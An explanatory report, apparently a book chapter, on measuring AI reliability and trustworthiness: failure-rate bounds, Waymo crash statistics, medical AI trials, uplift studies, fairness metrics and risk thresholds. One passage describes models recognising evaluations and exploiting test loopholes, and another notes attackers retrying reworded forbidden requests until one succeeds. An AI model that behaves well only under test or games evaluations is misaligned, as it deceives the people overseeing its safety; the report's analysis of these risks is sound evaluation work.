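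(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n

A model that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about ten failures a day.

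Knowing how often a dangerous situation arises can make the task much easier. If it arises in one conversation out of 10,000, the overall failure rate stays below one in a million as long as the system fails in less than 1% of those situations. An evaluator can show that by testing the situation 300 times without a failure. This shortcut works only if the estimate of one in 10,000 is right and the system does not fail in other situations the evaluator never thought to test.

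The 3/n rule also requires independent trials. Three hundred rewordings of one question are a much weaker test than 300 different questions, for the same reason that clustered questions widened the margins in Miller's reading test. The rule applies to ordinary users who run into a failure by chance, not to attackers who search for one. If each new wording of a forbidden request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 independent wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

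### When a system behaves differently in use

All of these calculations assume that the failure rate on the test will also hold in use, but it may not, because the inputs change. Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether loan applicants are creditworthy. Nobody can test it on every possible applicant, and it may do badly on someone unlike the people in its training data. In a conversation, what a user types also depends on the chatbot's previous reply, yet 143 of the 210 safety benchmarks (68%) that Yu and colleagues reviewed consist of isolated, single exchanges. Those benchmarks could not detect a model that declines a request the first time but gives in when the user keeps asking.

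The model may also change its behavior because it recognizes the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish test settings from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release. Error from evaluation awareness is worse than error from an unlucky choice of questions, which can push a score either way and shrinks as questions are added. If a model behaves well because it recognizes the test, even three million trials will underestimate its failure rate in real use, and the 3/n bound will hold only for its behavior under test.

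Capability scores can mislead too, by overstating how well a model would do real work. Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Scores could also overstate some dangers, since a model that answers questions about hacking very well may still fail to carry out an attack.

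Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing safety factors from engineering, where a bridge, for example, has to bear several times its expected load. A deployer that measured one failure in 10,000 might plan for one in 1,000. They do not propose a particular factor, but suggest basing it on expert judgment and the organization's tolerance for risk. They also treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on deployment risk. That is too pessimistic for a benchmark made up entirely of hostile prompts, because a model will usually fail more often on those than with ordinary customers.

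### Waymo and the choice of comparison driver

Once a system is in use, people can count actual harms instead of predicting them. To interpret the count, they usually compare it with human performance. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in US cities, has an unusually long record. In September 2026 the company claimed that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the figures cover 271 million driverless miles.

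Together, these numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026. The second figure is an estimate, and the result depends on it as much as on the count of actual crashes. An average that includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers is easier to beat than one that leaves them out. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile, Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. The fair comparison depends on whom the taxi replaces, which may be a drunk person driving home from a bar or a professional driving someone to the airport.

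The roads and the crash reporting also have to match. A mile on a freeway carries a different risk from a mile downtown, and Waymo's cars record their own collisions, whereas human drivers in a minor collision may never tell the police. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that data on human crashes are easy to get but equivalent data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through.

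The estimate also depends on which outcome is measured. For serious crashes, Waymo's estimated reduction is 95% instead of 82%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Both figures come from Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result and chose what to count and how to estimate the human crash rate.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a smaller advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. That rate implies about 64 Waymo crashes. Allowing only for chance in that number, the reduction could be anywhere from 61% to 76%, while the same calculation for Waymo's own study gives 79% to 85%.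 These ranges do not overlap, so the results probably differ because the studies used different crashes, places, dates or human drivers. Austin, Texas, was an exception to the IIHS result, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026).

Both studies support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, and the independent one makes it much more credible. The exact percentage is less certain. Neither study can show how the cars compare on deaths, because US drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven all 271 million miles without a death, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to the human average.

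### Diagnosis and breast screening

Microsoft has compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests before deciding on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes the results, which the company published in *Science* in October.

| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct | Difference |
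|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The system did slightly worse on the typical cases and the physicians did better, so its lead shrank by 14 points. A hospital deciding whether to use it in an emergency department should start from the second row. Even that row may not predict the benefit very well, because a generalist in a real hospital can ask a specialist about a difficult case. The score also counts every wrong diagnosis equally, whether it's a missed sprained wrist or a missed heart attack, and it doesn't measure whether patients recover.

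A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening came much closer to measuring what happens to patients. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening in which radiologists used AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so the researchers could use the second group to see what would have happened without AI, which Waymo had to estimate. The women also had cancer at the normal rate for people who attend screening, so the result already reflects real exposure.

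*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in *The Lancet*, gives the trial's full results. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the trial had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to the medical news site ecancer.

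The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These matter because they include tumors that screening missed and tumors that grew quickly. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that chance could explain.

The two results are consistent but not equally reassuring. If the groups were the same size, then for every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, 74 were found at screening and 26 later, before the next screening. The published percentages imply about 95 and 23 in the AI group. AI therefore helped radiologists find roughly 21 more cancers at screening, but only about 3 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the other 18 may be cancers that the next screening would have caught, so the women were diagnosed earlier. Some may be slow-growing tumors that would never have caused harm, and finding those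 raises the sensitivity without helping anyone. Longer follow-up could help distinguish the two. A comparison on a fixed set of old X-rays would not have revealed this uncertainty.

### Uplift studies

Nobody can run a trial to see whether an AI model leads to more biological attacks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. An uplift study is one way to estimate such a risk. It measures how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. NIST's draft guidance on evaluating uplift, dated November 24, 2026, is open for comments until February 22.

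In the basic design, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model and compare how they do on the same task. To study a dangerous skill, they would use a harmless task that requires similar abilities. The comparison group matters for the same reason that Waymo's comparison driver does. If the people without AI can use a search engine, the study measures how much the model helps beyond internet search, which is usually what someone deciding whether to release the model needs to know.

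Such studies need many participants. If 2 participants out of 50 succeed without AI and 5 out of 50 succeed with it, the success rate is 2.5 times as high, but the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets out 33 guidelines for these studies, recommends a stricter standard for new findings, with a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%.

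That paper also lists ways a randomized study can go wrong. People in the group without AI may secretly use it, which makes the uplift look smaller. The developer may update the model halfway through. AI may raise participants' scores by making their written work longer and more fluent, without making them more skilled. The word "uplift" also has no agreed meaning. RAND, a research organization, has used it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, has used it for studies of how malicious people might use AI to do harm. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means a change in performance from one model to the next.

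METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, describes how one of its studies went wrong. In early 2025, it had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. That August, it began a second study in which 57 programmers chose more than 800 tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The ten programmers returning from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

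METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. The study therefore lacked many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Other uplift studies are likely to have similar trouble, because the more useful people find AI, the harder it is to recruit them to work without it.

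One solution is to give everyone AI but vary the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Everyone had AI, and because the task was fixed, participants could not hold any tasks back. However, the study measures only how much more the newer model helps than the older one. To measure AI's total effect, an organization would still need a group working without it, or a chain of such comparisons that goes back to a group without AI.

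Some researchers doubt that these studies should aim for a single number. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial of a laboratory protocol on volunteers, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. It argues that regulators do not currently need one unambiguous answer on which to approve or stop a system. Detailed description is a better use of a small study than a test that is almost bound to be inconclusive. But a company has to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and without an estimate of the size of the effect, much of that decision is guesswork.

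A detailed record also lets researchers explain a result later. In a 2025 trial, language models did not give novices a measurable advantage in laboratory biology. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Without those conversations, readers might have attributed the result to the need for hands-on skill, which no chatbot can teach. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial's result holds only for the models its participants used, which were already out of date when the reanalysis appeared.

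## Why trustworthiness does not reduce to one number

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system may know how often it makes mistakes, how easily it leaks patient data and how differently it treats men and women. A single trustworthiness score would make the decision easier, but some properties conflict, so the ranking of systems can depend on how much weight each property gets. The weights would hardly matter if all the properties improved together, because the same system would come first whatever the weights. Conflicts can also arise within a single property, such as fairness.

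### Fairness metrics that cannot all be equal

Suppose a program flags people in two groups. It seems reasonable to want a flag to be equally reliable in both groups (equal precision), the program to catch the same share of real cases in both (equal sensitivity), and harmless people in both to run the same risk of a false alarm. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation links the three metrics to the base rate:

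False-alarm rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity

The equation follows from counting. A group of N people with base rate r contains N × r real cases, and the program flags N × r × sensitivity of them. For each correct flag there are, on average, (1 − precision) / precision false ones, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of false alarms. Dividing by the number of harmless people, N × (1 − r), gives the false-alarm rate.

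A program might have 80% precision and 80% sensitivity in two groups of 1,000 people each, one with a base rate of 50% and the other 20%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 200 |
| Real cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Harmless people | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group 1 is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group 2. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows more generally that when base rates differ, two groups can have equal precision and equal sensitivity only if their false-alarm rates differ too. The program also flags 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, so it fails a fourth test, demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates. If a flag meant a job offer, group 2's selection rate would be 40% of group 1's. Under the four-fifths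 rule in US employment guidelines, a rate below 80% of the most favored group's counts as evidence of adverse impact.

A program that reports probabilities instead of flags has the same problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions. The probabilities should be well calibrated in each group, real cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should harmless cases. Call the average score of real cases x and that of harmless cases y. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal its base rate, so r × x + (1 − r) × y = r, which rearranges to

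y = [r / (1 − r)] × (1 − x)

If two groups have different base rates, the same x and y can satisfy this for both only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. For flags, the conditions can also be compatible if the program never raises a false alarm, because its false-alarm rate is then zero in both groups even if it misses some real cases. The conflict does not depend on how the scores are produced, so replacing the program with a human judge would not avoid it.

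### What COMPAS could and could not equalize

The COMPAS dispute made this result widely known. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* includes the counts needed to calculate both sides' metrics.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 45% | 23% | ProPublica |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% | ProPublica |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | Northpointe |
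| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% | |

Because the base rates differ, a tool with equal precision for the two groups must have unequal false-alarm rates, unequal miss rates, or both. Northpointe could not have fixed the unequal error rates ProPublica found without giving up some of the equality in precision it was defending or making COMPAS much worse at predicting who would reoffend. Chouldechova calculates that if COMPAS had had the same precision and false-alarm rate for Black defendants as it had for white defendants, it would have missed about 70% of Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

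How much each metric matters depends on how courts use the scores. If a high-risk rating added ten months to a sentence, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two months more on average than white defendants who did not. Chouldechova notes that some programs instead use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a person wrongly rated high-risk may benefit. She thinks accepting unequal precision is the best compromise in at least some cases, because the alternatives can reduce harm to some defendants while increasing it for others.

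Equal precision between races does not imply equal precision between other groups. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. COMPAS was therefore unfair to women by the standard Northpointe used to defend it on race.

The records also had problems. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the false-alarm and miss rates, but precision depends on the base rate, and correcting the mistake would lower overall precision from 61% to about 52%. A deeper problem, which no correction to the dataset can fix, is that the records show new arrests rather than new crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every metric in the table could be misleading.

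### How much the conflict matters in practice

Few people would object to a fairness gap of one percentage point, and allowing small gaps makes the conflict much less severe. If a program has 60% precision and 60% sensitivity for both Black and white COMPAS defendants, its false-alarm rates for the two groups must differ by about 16 points. Allowing precision to be 5 points higher for Black defendants and sensitivity to be 5 points higher for white defendants can shrink that difference to about 6 points.

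Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of precision, false-alarm rate and miss rate that are arithmetically possible when each may differ between groups by up to 5 points. They found many such combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. The newer result suggests that base rates can differ by a fair amount and still allow approximate fairness.

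Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, with mixed results. On a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates for girls and boys differed by 0.3 percentage points, they could find a fair selection of any size. On the Ukrainian language exam they found none, although the base rates differed by only 6.4 points. Only about 7% of students had the outcome on that exam, so the 6.4-point difference made it two and a half times as common among boys as among girls.

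Even the successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search used the actual outcomes, whereas a bank has to choose borrowers before it knows who will repay. Bell and colleagues reason that if a fair selection exists, so does a model that would make it, since a model could simply list the right people. Their experiment shows that a fair model is mathematically possible, but not that anyone could train one.

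Correcting an existing model is more practical, but it can make the model less fair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a common correction that gives each group its own threshold. The correction reduced the gap in flag rates in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it had been below 5. Some of the widening may be chance, since a tiny gap has little room to shrink, and four cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on separate data. A company that applied the correction automatically to every model could still make some of its fairest ones less fair.

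### Conflicts between privacy, fairness and accuracy

Trade-offs between different properties are usually found through experiments, so a better technique might reduce or remove them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, collects several in its chapter on responsible AI. Many involve differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to hide whether a particular person's data was included. The noise also hides real patterns, especially those that appear in only a few records.

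In one of the studies, Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of facial images and tried to improve one property at a time. Differential privacy improved privacy on all four datasets but reduced fairness, explainability and accuracy. Accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points. Training for fairness worked only on the dataset with the greatest demographic imbalance. Training on more varied images, which was meant to make the classifiers more robust, also improved accuracy and explainability and only slightly reduced privacy and fairness. No method improved all four targeted properties.

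In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied institutions that train a shared model without pooling their data. Fairness here means that the model works about equally well for each institution, not that it treats demographic groups equally. According to Stanford HAI, in a scenario with brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, stronger privacy protection reduced accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. Conversely, when the researchers gave more weight to the institutions the model served worst, attackers could extract somewhat more information about the training data.

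Encryption, which hides the institutions' updates without adding noise, kept fairness more stable but took two to three times as much computing power. A hospital group with enough money for the extra computing could therefore have better privacy and fairness together. More computing would not change the arithmetic behind the COMPAS result, however, unless it made the predictions better.

The choice of metric can also hide a trade-off. Wasif and colleagues compared evenly and unevenly distributed data under nine privacy methods. On credit card fraud, the difference in accuracy rounded to zero at three decimal places for every method. But only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent, so accuracy is a poor measure of how much fraud a model catches, as with the bank's payments.

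Stanford HAI also says that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, but offers less support for this. Its main evidence is a comparison by Cecchini and colleagues of 11 language models, each scored from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had the best accuracy (0.67) and robustness (0.91), while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxic output. Because the models differ in size, training data and developer, the comparison cannot show whether making a given model safer reduces its accuracy. It does show that which model ranks first can depend on the property measured. The negative correlation that Desai and colleagues found between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks is better evidence that safety involves a trade-off, though with helpfulness rather than accuracy.

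Stanford HAI's summary that improving one property "consistently degraded others" is a little too strong, given the improvements from more varied training images. The studies also cover narrow tasks and mostly old models, but they show that nobody can assume a gain in one property leaves the rest unchanged.

### The gaps in what developers report

Developers have not published most of the numbers needed to compare current models on all these properties. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results were available for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible results for nine capability benchmarks, but only 5 of 63 for nine benchmarks of safety and other aspects of responsible AI. Three of those 5 were for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers do test these properties internally, as Stanford HAI points out, but they rarely publish results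 on benchmarks that their competitors also use.

The gaps also make it hard to measure progress. Stanford HAI found no standardized data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time, and no shared framework for comparing trade-offs. If a new model is more private than the last one, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it is also less fair.

### Trustworthiness and trust

A company can't avoid this problem by asking users how much they trust its system, because that measures their perception of the system rather than its actual qualities, such as reliability. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, explains that researchers use "trustworthiness" for both. Users' perception can be wrong, and the review cites research by Tan and colleagues that found laypeople often trusted ChatGPT too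 much on legal questions.

Trust can also fall while a measured quality stays the same. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital triage system that its developer retrained during an outbreak. Its accuracy was stable, but its explanations became useless for talking to patients' families, and some clinicians stopped trusting it. They had noticed a real fault that the accuracy figure did not measure.

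Surveys of trust help predict whether people will check a system's answers. Adding them to a trustworthiness score is riskier, because the score could then rise when a chatbot becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Leaving people out altogether would also bias the score. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the research they reviewed often favors technical precision over social and ethical questions, so a score that combined only the metrics from that research would do the same.

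### How to build a composite score

A composite score combines several metrics into one number. The evaluator first normalizes the metrics, which puts them on a common scale, usually from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The evaluator then gives each metric a weight and combines them, often by averaging or by taking the worst value.

Suppose a hospital is comparing two systems that flag patients for urgent follow-up, and it scores each from 0 to 1 on accuracy, fairness and privacy. An accuracy of 80% scores 0 and 100% scores 1. For fairness, a 20-point gap between men's and women's false-alarm rates scores 0 and no gap scores 1. For privacy, the hospital measures how often an attacker can tell whether a patient's record was in the training data. A system scores 0 if the attacker is always right and 1 if the attacker does no better than a coin toss.

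| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% → 0.8 | 90% → 0.5 |
| Gap in false-alarm rates | 12 points → 0.4 | 4 points → 0.8 |
| Attacker's success rate | 70% → 0.6 | 65% → 0.7 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.60 | **0.67** |
| Average with 60% on accuracy, 20% on each of the others | **0.68** | 0.60 |
| Worst value | 0.4 | **0.5** |

System B ranks first with equal weights, and A ranks first when accuracy counts for 60%. The weights determine how much a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. One extra point of accuracy makes up for one extra point in the false-alarm gap with equal weights, but for three extra points when accuracy counts for 60%.

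Normalizing can change the result just as easily, and people are less likely to notice. If the hospital decided that any accuracy of 90% or below should score 0, A's accuracy score would drop to 0.6 and B's to 0. With equal weights, A would then score higher than B, 0.53 to 0.50, although neither the systems nor the weights had changed.

Taking the worst value prevents a system from making up for poor fairness with excellent accuracy. But the other values have no effect, so a system that scored 0.4 on all three properties would tie with A. The result also depends heavily on the normalization, because this method treats 0.4 for fairness and 0.4 for privacy as equally bad.

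Missing results also complicate a combined score. If A's developer did not publish the false-alarm gap and the hospital averaged the two remaining scores, A would get 0.70 and overtake B. Counting a missing result as zero would remove the incentive to hide bad ones, but it would also penalize a developer who had used a different test. Stanford HAI's comparison is missing 58 of 63 results, so the rule for handling missing results could easily affect a ranking more than the published results would.

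### Whether to publish a summary or a profile

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to publish composite scores. A buyer comparing ten systems on seven properties has 70 numbers and will summarize them somehow, probably with unstated weights that change from one system to the next. A published formula at least lets others see the weights and argue about them. Ferrario also describes a use in monitoring, where a single "trustworthiness level" can show whether a system as a whole is still working properly when some of its metrics have risen and others have fallen.

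Very different systems can get the same composite score. Stanford HAI reports on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores questions the model declines. A model that answers every question and gets 60% right would score 20 out of 100. So would a model that answers only 20% of the questions and gets them all right. A quiz writer with time to check the answers might prefer the first model, but a pharmacist would be much safer with the second. An average can also hide a low score on one benchmark. Most recent models average between 0.90 and 0.98 across the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, but a model could average 0.90 with perfect scores on four of them and 0.5 on the fifth.

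A seller can also choose what goes into the composite. In another of Ferrario's cases, a vendor offers two versions of a facial recognition system for airport border control and wants a much higher fee for one because it scores better on the vendor's index of "system operational adequacy". The officials find that the two are equally accurate and that the expensive one is only faster, which makes no difference to passengers waiting in line. They could see this only because the vendor's documentation gave separate results as well as the index.

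A profile lists each property separately, so it avoids this concealment and lets buyers apply their own priorities. Buyers can also set a limit for each property. A hospital could reject any system with a false-alarm gap above 10 points, however accurate it is, which would eliminate A before any averaging. But a profile often doesn't show which system is best overall, and a busy buyer may look only at the most familiar number, which is usually accuracy.

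Publishing both seems better than publishing only one, provided that the composite comes with its formula and some indication of how much the weights affect the ranking. In the hospital example, if fairness and privacy count equally, A wins if accuracy gets more than about 45% of the total weight, and B wins if it gets less. Knowing this threshold is more useful than either average alone, because a buyer only has to decide whether accuracy deserves more or less than that share, not its exact weight.

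## How organizations choose metrics and thresholds under different risk tolerances

A hospital that knows its ranking flips when accuracy gets 45% of the weight still has to decide whether accuracy deserves that much. NIST leaves such decisions to each organization but suggests how to make them. Its Playbook, a companion to the AI RMF, lists possible actions for each function, including *Measure*, which covers metrics and limits. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, sorts the more than 100 suggestions in *Measure*. Few small organizations could carry out all of them, but the main ones fit into a procedure that a single clinic could follow.

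### From a list of harms to a set of limits

Suppose a skin clinic wants a program that flags suspicious moles in photographs for a dermatologist to review. The clinic first lists what could go wrong. The program could miss a melanoma, send healthy patients for biopsies, work worse on dark skin, or leak photographs. Dermatologists might also start to rely on it and look less carefully at moles it has not flagged. For security risks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness, the technique and the estimated impact. The clinic could replace "photographs could leak" with "a former employee downloads photographs with an old password," which is specific enough to test.

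NIST advises organizations to measure the most significant risks first. Rough estimates of probability and severity are enough to rank a missed melanoma above a needless biopsy.

The clinic then picks a metric for each harm near the top of its list. It uses sensitivity to track missed melanomas, specificity to track needless biopsies, and separate sensitivities for lighter and darker skin to detect unequal performance. NIST suggests that an organization document its criteria for these choices and the metrics it considered but did not use. The second record is easy to skip, but it lets a later reader ask whether the clinic dropped a metric because it was uninformative or because the result was embarrassing.

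The next step is to set limits. The Playbook suggests defining acceptable performance and deciding what to do when a system falls outside it. Winters and Fergusson list some possible responses, such as having a person review the case or warning users that the system is operating outside its valid range. The clinic might require a sensitivity of at least 90% and have a dermatologist look at every photograph from any group for which the program falls short. It should also decide whether the 90% minimum applies to the measured figure or to the whole confidence interval. In a test on 100 melanomas, a measured sensitivity of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the program passes either way. A measured 92% passes only under the first rule, because the true figure could be as low as 87%.

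Some harms will have no metric. Finding out whether dermatologists become careless could take a year of observation, which the clinic may not be able to afford. NIST asks organizations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and to justify leaving them out. The Playbook also suggests estimating how often such risks occur and how severe they are when deciding whether to go ahead with a system's next version. A useful record would give the harm, the reason for not measuring it, a rough guess at its size, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Without it, later readers of the test results may assume that the clinic checked for carelessness and found none. The framework is voluntary, however, and an organization can keep the record to itself.

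After the program goes into use, the clinic compares its results with those from the original test and with the limits. A new camera or a younger group of patients could change the results. NIST recommends reassessing the metrics as well as the system, developing new metrics when the old ones are inadequate, and using testers who did not build the system. NIST is due to revise the Playbook once it finishes updating the AI RMF.

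### What a miss and a false alarm cost

The clinic's 90% minimum was a guess. If it can say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, it can derive a threshold. Let p be the probability that a mole is cancerous, C_miss the cost of missing a cancer and C_fa the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing extra. Flagging the mole has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa, because it is a mistake only if the mole is harmless. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

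p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa

which rearranges to

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If missing a cancer and flagging a harmless mole are equally bad, the clinic should flag moles that are more likely than not to be cancerous. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it should flag any mole with a probability above 1/20, or 5%. This rule depends on good calibration. If the program reports 4% for moles that turn out to be cancerous 10% of the time, the clinic would leave them unflagged even though their actual risk is above 5%.

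Many systems give only a yes or no, so the clinic must choose between systems instead of setting a threshold. Suppose it tests two of them on the same 1,000 moles, 100 of them cancerous.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| Specificity | 80% | 98% |
| Misses | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 180 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 81.5% | 95.2% |

Y is much more accurate, but it misses six times as many cancers as X. Choosing X avoids 25 misses and adds 162 false alarms, so X is better if a miss is more than 162 / 25, or about 6.5, times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would consider a missed melanoma far worse than six or seven unnecessary biopsies.

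The cost rule gives the same answer. X flags 187 more moles than Y, and 25 of them (13.4%) are cancerous. If a miss is as bad as 6.48 false alarms, the threshold for flagging is 1 / 7.48, which is also 13.4%. X and Y could be the same program with two different thresholds.

The clinic could also use no program and refer either every patient or no patients for a biopsy. Comparing all four options shows when each is cheapest.

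| Cost of one miss | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Less than about 0.26 false alarms | Flag nothing |
| 0.26 to 6.5 false alarms | System Y |
| 6.5 to 144 false alarms | System X |
| More than 144 false alarms | Flag everything |

These figures hold only when 10% of the moles are cancerous. For a base rate of r, the break-even point between X and Y is 0.72 × (1 − r) / r. In a public screening program where 1% of the moles were cancerous, a miss would have to be worse than 71 false alarms to justify X. If that program and a specialist clinic with a 10% base rate both judged a miss to be as bad as 50 false alarms, Y would be the better choice for the program and X for the clinic.

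Minimizing expected loss treats ten small losses as equal to one loss ten times as large. An organization with a low risk tolerance may prefer a cap, such as no more than 10 misses per 1,000 cases. Only X meets that cap, however small the loss assigned to each miss. Staffing can also limit how many cases a system can flag. X flags 275 moles per 1,000 and Y flags 88, so a clinic with time to examine only 100 of every 1,000 could not use X as it stands.

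The answer also depends on whose costs the clinic counts. If a false alarm costs the clinic $100 and a miss costs it an average of $500 in legal claims, the ratio is 5 and Y is the cheaper choice. If the clinic also counts the harm to the patient and puts a miss at $5,000, the ratio is 50 and X is much better. Both calculations use the same test results, and the arithmetic is right in both.

### Fields where tolerance is a number

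Some industries have agreed on numerical limits for failure. The international standard IEC 61508, for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels. Equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutoff, may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands at level 1, and between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 at level 4. Engineers choose a level by working backward from how often an accident would be tolerable. If a chemical plant needs its shutoff once every 10 years and its owner will tolerate an explosion once every 20,000 years, the shutoff may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which falls within level 3.

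In aviation, US and European guidance says that a catastrophic failure should have an average probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. This figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate by 100. European guidance acknowledges that the 100 was arbitrary. The target is still useful because every manufacturer designs to the same figure.

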